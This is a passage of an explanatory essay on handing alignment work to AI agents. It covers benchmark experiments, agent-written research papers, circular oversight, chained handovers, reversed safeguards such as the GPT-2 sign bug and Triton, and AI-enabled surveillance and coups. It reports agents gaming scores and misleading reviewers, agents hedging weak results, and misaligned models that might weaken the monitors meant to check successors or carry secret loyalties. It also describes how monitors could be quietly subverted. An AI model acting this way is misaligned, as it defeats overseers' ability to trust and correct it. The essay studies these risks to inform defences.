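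They also suggest experiments that could show how serious the problem is. In one, an agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with help from AI. This would roughly measure how often reviewers miss errors. In another, agents would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check properly.

### Ten problems with a score

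The best results so far come from research where agents can measure their progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

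Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and social bias. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the others' results, proposed a training method, and tested it by training a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The rules forbade copying good behaviour from a stronger model.

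Each problem had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. For every benchmark, the score was

share of gap closed = (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

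According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in nearly all the tests with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero,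 perhaps because the researchers had to submit untested first drafts.

Anthropic's summary highlights deception, where agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The human figure is an average across six researchers. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's best method, which was only 20% ahead of it according to the same summary. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

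Another of their experiments is closer to the handover plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet had been working to raise the early version's score on that audit, so, unlike in the main experiment, the audit was not an independent test.

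These successes are compatible with the argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had benchmarks, and they warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The paper's later title is more accurate than its original one, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

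Some of the details support Bowkis's worries. When agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, so the many studies contained very few independent ideas.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Most research has no built-in score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, so that they couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then graded the result as a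 conference reviewer would.

Both rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups with very little help. Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

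The AI reviewer built into the set-up never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. More AI criticism would therefore do little to improve a safety assessment unless the agent or somebody else can tell which criticisms are fatal.

The agent studying tables of data tried several signals, found that none worked, and argued that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". In a safety assessment, the same mistake would be to look for six signs of scheming, find none, and conclude that the agent isn't scheming.

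Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results in the papers. The experts spotted the agents' errors, but they had spent months on the same questions, and people reviewing new safety research often won't have that advantage. If agents learn to write persuasively before their judgement improves, their errors will be harder to spot.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar weaknesses, but developers have since released stronger models, and the next round of tests could turn out differently.

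### When AI builds the checks on AI

An agent that helps assess its successor may also have helped write the assessment software. An outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 raised this issue. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because that would take both great stealth and some awareness of its own situation, and the model did poorly on tests of each.

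In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) responded to DeepMind's safety case with counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. In one, they challenge DeepMind's assumption that people will oversee AI at least as well as companies oversee their staff. If AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software that later oversee AI, the oversight is no longer independent of what it oversees. The objection to the AI Nanny was also about circularity, but the Nanny was hypothetical, whereas AI developers already use AI to write much of their code.

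The reviewers describe two ways this research could go wrong. A misaligned model could deliberately weaken the checks that its successors will face. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. Staff could also come to rely too much on AI, giving it more to do and checking it less as it does good work, until nobody understands the system well enough to notice a fault. This requires no bad intent, and the reviewers find it highly plausible without strong controls.

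Having a person approve everything wouldn't fully solve the problem. The reviewers point out that in DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

The review also has limits. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, had little contact with DeepMind, and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release. They found a gap in a published argument but no evidence that any of DeepMind's monitors had been compromised.

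Chen's experiment had the same circularity on a small scale, because Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and checked for cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, while a few had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but a monitor built on the same model as the AI researcher may share its blind spots.

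Other parts of the set-up didn't depend on a model's judgement. The operating system kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, and the evaluator would not score code that had changed since its approval. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before it saw any results, which made it harder to invent a justification later. Developers could use such controls in more open-ended research too, although the controls don't check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

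### Ten handovers in a row

Small risks add up over a chain. Call a handover sound if the assessment was right to conclude that the next agent was safe. If each handover is sound with probability 0.95, and the handovers are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is

0.95¹⁰ = about 0.60.

| Chance that each handover is sound | All sound after 5 | All sound after 10 | All sound after 20 |
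|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Nobody has measured the chance for a real handover, so the table only shows how demanding a long chain is. Developers could take fewer, larger steps, but the plan relies on each agent being only a little more capable than the one that helps assess it.

Real handovers wouldn't be independent. If all ten assessments used one method that either works every time or fails every time, the chance that all ten are sound would be 95%. That is better than the 60% for independent assessments, but in the other 5% of cases every assessment is wrong, and a later one is unlikely to expose the mistake.

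Dependence between handovers can also make the chain more likely to fail. After several good results, people may relax their checks, as NASA did with the shuttle's seals, so one sound handover makes the next one riskier. In the extreme case, each of ten handovers has a 5% chance of failing, but no chain contains two failures. The chances then add up to 50%, so all ten handovers are sound only half the time.

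The risk may not stay at 5% either. Later agents will be more capable, and their research will probably be harder to check. If the chance of failure rose by two percentage points at each handover, from 5% at the first to 23% at the tenth, the chance that all ten are sound would be only about 22%. Supporters of the plan hope the risk will fall, because each agent should leave better research tools to the next. If the chance of failure halved at each handover, the chance that all ten are sound would be about 90%.

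The first few handovers therefore matter a great deal, and people are also best able to check them. A team could repeat the most important experiments with a different method and software that no earlier agent wrote. This would be slow, but it could expose a false assumption before later assessments came to depend on it.

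## Safeguards turned against their purpose, by error or by intent

A safeguard can pass every assessment and still do great harm if somebody later reverses its purpose. It offers an attacker more than an ordinary component does because it contains a model of what is harmful, which it uses to recognise harm, needs wide access to the activity it judges, and often has the authority to stop things. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents has all three features. Someone who took it over could read the agents' sessions, hide their misbehaviour, or raise false alerts until staff paused the company's research.

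### The reversed sign in GPT-2's training

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. Labellers picked the best of several samples, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

reward = predicted rating − penalty for departing from ordinary language.

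The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that appeared when the team reorganised its code. The bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The combined effect was that GPT-2 sought bad ratings while still writing natural language:

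reward = −predicted rating − penalty for departing from ordinary language.

GPT-2 was mistakenly being trained to write text that people would rate poorly. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. A less accurate reward model would probably have done less damage, because it would have been worse at predicting what people disliked.

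The labellers could have seen the problem during training but had no way to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line.

A test before training could have caught the bug even earlier. Suppose the researchers had run the finished code on ten pairs of texts, each with one text that people clearly preferred. If a working reward ranks 90% of pairs correctly, a reversed one ranks about 10% correctly. Rejecting the code if it ranked five or fewer pairs correctly would accept a reversed reward about once in 7,000 tests and reject a working one about once in 600. The test has to use the number that training receives, because the reward model's own predictions weren't the problem.

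Partial reversals are harder to catch. If a monitor that normally gets 90% of pairs right had the wrong sign for one of twenty kinds of danger, it would still get 86% of a mixed set right, so testers need test examples of every kind.

Some errors also go unnoticed because the people who are supposed to catch them like the results. When Ziegler's team trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts, which kept the summaries accurate but wasn't the kind of quality the researchers wanted, and no labeller would have stopped the training over it.

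In a more recent but less extreme case, training before the attack on Hugging Face sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents for probing the systems around them.

### Drug software that searched for poisons

People can also reverse a safeguard on purpose. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had software that penalised toxicity when it searched for new medicines. Before a Swiss conference on arms control, the company reversed the penalty to see what would happen. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022 as a warning, and nobody made any of the molecules.

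*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for finding cancer drugs, notes that this demonstration showed how easily people can redirect such software, but not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted, because nobody tested them. An attacker would still have to make one of the molecules, which Urbina and colleagues thought was easier than it should be because companies that make chemicals to order face few checks.

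AI filters could have the same problem. A filter that can tell a useful answer about weapons from a useless one contains some of the knowledge it is supposed to protect. Someone who stole the filter could use its scores to search for better answers. A more accurate filter would be more useful to a thief, though that is a weak reason to use a less accurate one.

Urbina and colleagues had spent decades using computers to improve health, and wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". They recommend ethical training for scientists, a hotline for reporting misuse, and letting outsiders use a model only through an interface its owner controls, with the code and data available on request. The owner can then refuse suspicious requests. These access controls don't restrain the owner, who in this case was the one who turned the safeguard against its purpose.

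### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, attackers took over the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The system was meant to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed their Triton software to make the safety system work unsafely while appearing normal.

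A silently disabled safeguard can be much worse than one that people know is broken. Suppose a plant needs its safety system once every ten years, and the system fails on one in a thousand of those occasions. The plant would then have an accident about once in 10,000 years. If an attacker has secretly disabled the system, the plant would have one about every ten years, or sooner if the attacker can also create the emergency. Meanwhile, the operators will keep running the plant as if they were protected.

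The Triton malware failed because of its own bugs. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. Investigators then found the intruders. The Justice Department counts two emergency shutdowns in all. The shutdowns looked like false interventions because nothing was wrong with the plant itself, but they exposed the attack. Engineers who find no reason for a shutdown should therefore examine the safety system too.

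The plant was fortunate, because the attackers already had complete remote control of the safety system. The FBI calls Triton the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and loss of life if a plant became unsafe. The US government has attributed the attack to a Russian government research institute. A 2021 indictment charged an institute employee, Evgeny Gladkikh, and alleged that the conspirators later tried and failed to break into a US company with similar refineries. No court has tested those allegations.

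The case shows that skilled attackers will target a safeguard itself, even one with a single simple job. An AI monitor may be easier to subvert without being noticed. Triton's bugs made the controllers react, but an attacker who raised an AI monitor's alarm threshold would cause no crash, and staff might welcome the drop in false alarms.

### Surveillance against catastrophe

The owner of a monitor can misuse it without breaking in. This matters most for monitors with the widest reach. The best-known argument for building such a monitor is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019).

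Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as an easy way to make a nuclear bomb at home. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, the police can't reliably prevent crimes before they happen, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use the technology.

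Bostrom argues that if a new technology put mass destruction within anyone's reach, people would need extremely effective preventive policing, though he doesn't claim that the world is vulnerable in this way. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI searches the recordings for signs of danger.

A system that policed people for catastrophic plots would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people were plotting a catastrophe, and any plotter the system missed would succeed. A system that detected 99% of them would miss ten. If misses were independent, a 99% chance of catching all 1,000 would require a 99.999% chance of catching each one. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent people, it would accuse about 8 million. An official could also flag a political opponent to harass them, and that false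 accusation would be hard to tell apart from the millions made by mistake.

The recordings that reveal a weapons workshop would also reveal a journalist's source or workers planning a strike. An owner might be able to change the target just by giving the AI a new instruction, and anyone who objected would have to organise under the surveillance they opposed. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that general AI could give the groups that control it overwhelming military, economic or political power, and that those groups could use the AI to plan political takeovers. They also expect AI systems to become harder to replace as people rely on them more. Both effects would help whoever ran the surveillance stay in power.

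Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why this threat could reach established democracies. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. AI that could do those jobs would remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that armies or governments then use. A few insiders could keep the best AI capabilities for hacking, weapons development and strategy to themselves.

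An overseer AI with a secret loyalty could approve everything its master's systems did and block what everyone else's systems did. Exclusive access is a more awkward problem because ordinary safety measures can create it. Trusted access schemes, for instance, reduce misuse by outsiders but leave the abilities with a smaller group. The paper is about AI that could replace most of a state's staff, so its argument can't be tested against past cases. Even so, past coups depended on human cooperation, which is a good reason to take the argument seriously.

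### When nothing gentler would work

Defenders of such surveillance can accept all these dangers and still argue that some risks may leave no gentler option. If anyone could destroy a city from their kitchen, punishing them afterwards would achieve little, and a ban that 99.9% of people obeyed would still fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argue that making some general AI systems safe isn't enough, and that any full solution must also make most of the others safe or stop them from doing serious damage.

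*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that surveillance isn't necessary even if there is a "black ball", a technology that would destroy civilization by default, because vaccines, drugs and protective equipment can spread protection as widely as the danger. It also argues that surveillance isn't sufficient, because nothing would compel a state that could watch everyone to use that power to stop pandemics.

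This is a good answer for diseases and for many computer attacks, where defenders can fix the weakness. It is less convincing for a cheap weapon that nobody can defend against, or for an AI that can find new weaknesses faster than people can fix them.

Bostrom wrote that he would say almost nothing about the downsides of stronger policing and global government, partly because they are already well known. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone who looks for unappreciated benefits should look for unappreciated harms too. AI-enabled coups may be one such harm, since older arguments about police states mostly assumed that running one would take many willing people.

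The disagreement depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is without surveillance. Suppose the chance is 10% this century, surveillance would cut it to 2%, and surveillance would add a 5% chance of lasting tyranny. Leaving out its other costs, surveillance is then worth having unless tyranny is more than 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe:

8% × harm of catastrophe > 5% × harm of tyranny.

If the chance of catastrophe were only 1%, and surveillance cut it to 0.2%, tyranny would have to be less than about a sixth as bad as the catastrophe for the surveillance to be worthwhile. Nobody knows any of these numbers well, and people who already fear one outcome more can easily choose numbers that support their view.

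Bostrom argues that in some scenarios a surveillance system would have to exist before a black ball is invented, so waiting for evidence of one could be too late. That may be true, but the same reasoning would justify surveillance against any imaginable weapon. A government could prepare some of the less intrusive parts of the system in advance, such as controls on rare materials or very large computing projects, without recording everybody's conversations.

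### Limits on whoever controls the monitor

The most obvious remedy is to divide authority over the monitor among several controllers. Suppose each controller has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse the monitor and a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If the controllers are independent, how many of them must agree greatly affects both the risk of abuse and the risk that too few can be reached in an emergency.

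| Who must agree to use the power | Chance that enough controllers would abuse it | Chance that too few are reachable in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The only controller | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 6% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 67% |

Requiring three of five controllers to agree is better on both counts than having one controller. But if one president appointed all five and chose only loyal people, the chance of abuse could return to 5% or more. Dividing authority also causes delay, which an attacker can exploit by acting quickly.

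A single labeller should be able to halt a training run, because an unnecessary halt usually does little harm. Switching off the monitor or changing what it looks for should require several people to agree, so that an intruder can't leave everyone unprotected by fooling or bribing one person.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend dividing control of AI systems by sharing the most capable ones among several groups and having governments buy from several independent suppliers. That would make it harder to capture an entire army through a secret loyalty in one company's systems. But it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities and give thieves more places to steal them from.

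The paper also recommends outside audits to look for secret loyalties. An auditor could compare the monitor in use with the version the authorities approved, and check a random sample of its alarms for political targets. These checks would make it harder for an owner to change the monitor's target unnoticed.

Audits can fail if a system's owner decides what the auditor may see, as OpenAI partly did in METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. Auditors are also targets because they need access and keep records. According to the FBI, the intruders behind the Triton attack later broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded. An auditor's notes on a monitor's weak points would be at least as useful to such intruders.

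Narrow permissions reduce the damage that either an intruder or an owner can do. The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on their own network, lock up the controllers, and let data flow out through a one-way link. Operators should also get an alarm whenever somebody sets a controller to accept new programming. The equivalent for an AI monitor might be to let it pause an agent but not edit the agent's work, and to let people outside the team that runs the monitor see any change to it.

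A narrow monitor misses anything outside its scope, and owners will want to widen it after each miss, as Boeing widened the powers of MCAS. Isolation also makes repairs slower. Triton targeted a type of controller whose maker released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that plants were still using older versions.

Expiry dates deal with powers that outlast the reason for them. A government might get emergency surveillance powers for two years, after which legislators would have to vote to keep them. Instead of opponents needing a majority to end the surveillance, supporters would need one to continue it, which is harder to assemble if the danger has passed.

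Expiry dates have a mixed record. The US Congress put them on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed those powers repeatedly before some lapsed in 2020. Whoever runs the surveillance can also influence a renewal vote by choosing which threats to reveal beforehand.

A government that controls the police might ignore the expiry date. Engineers could build the date into the monitor, so that it stops working unless several independent bodies renew its permission. That would be harder to ignore, but an attacker would know when the monitor might lapse and could wait until then, and a deadlocked legislature could end the protection unintentionally by failing to agree on renewal.
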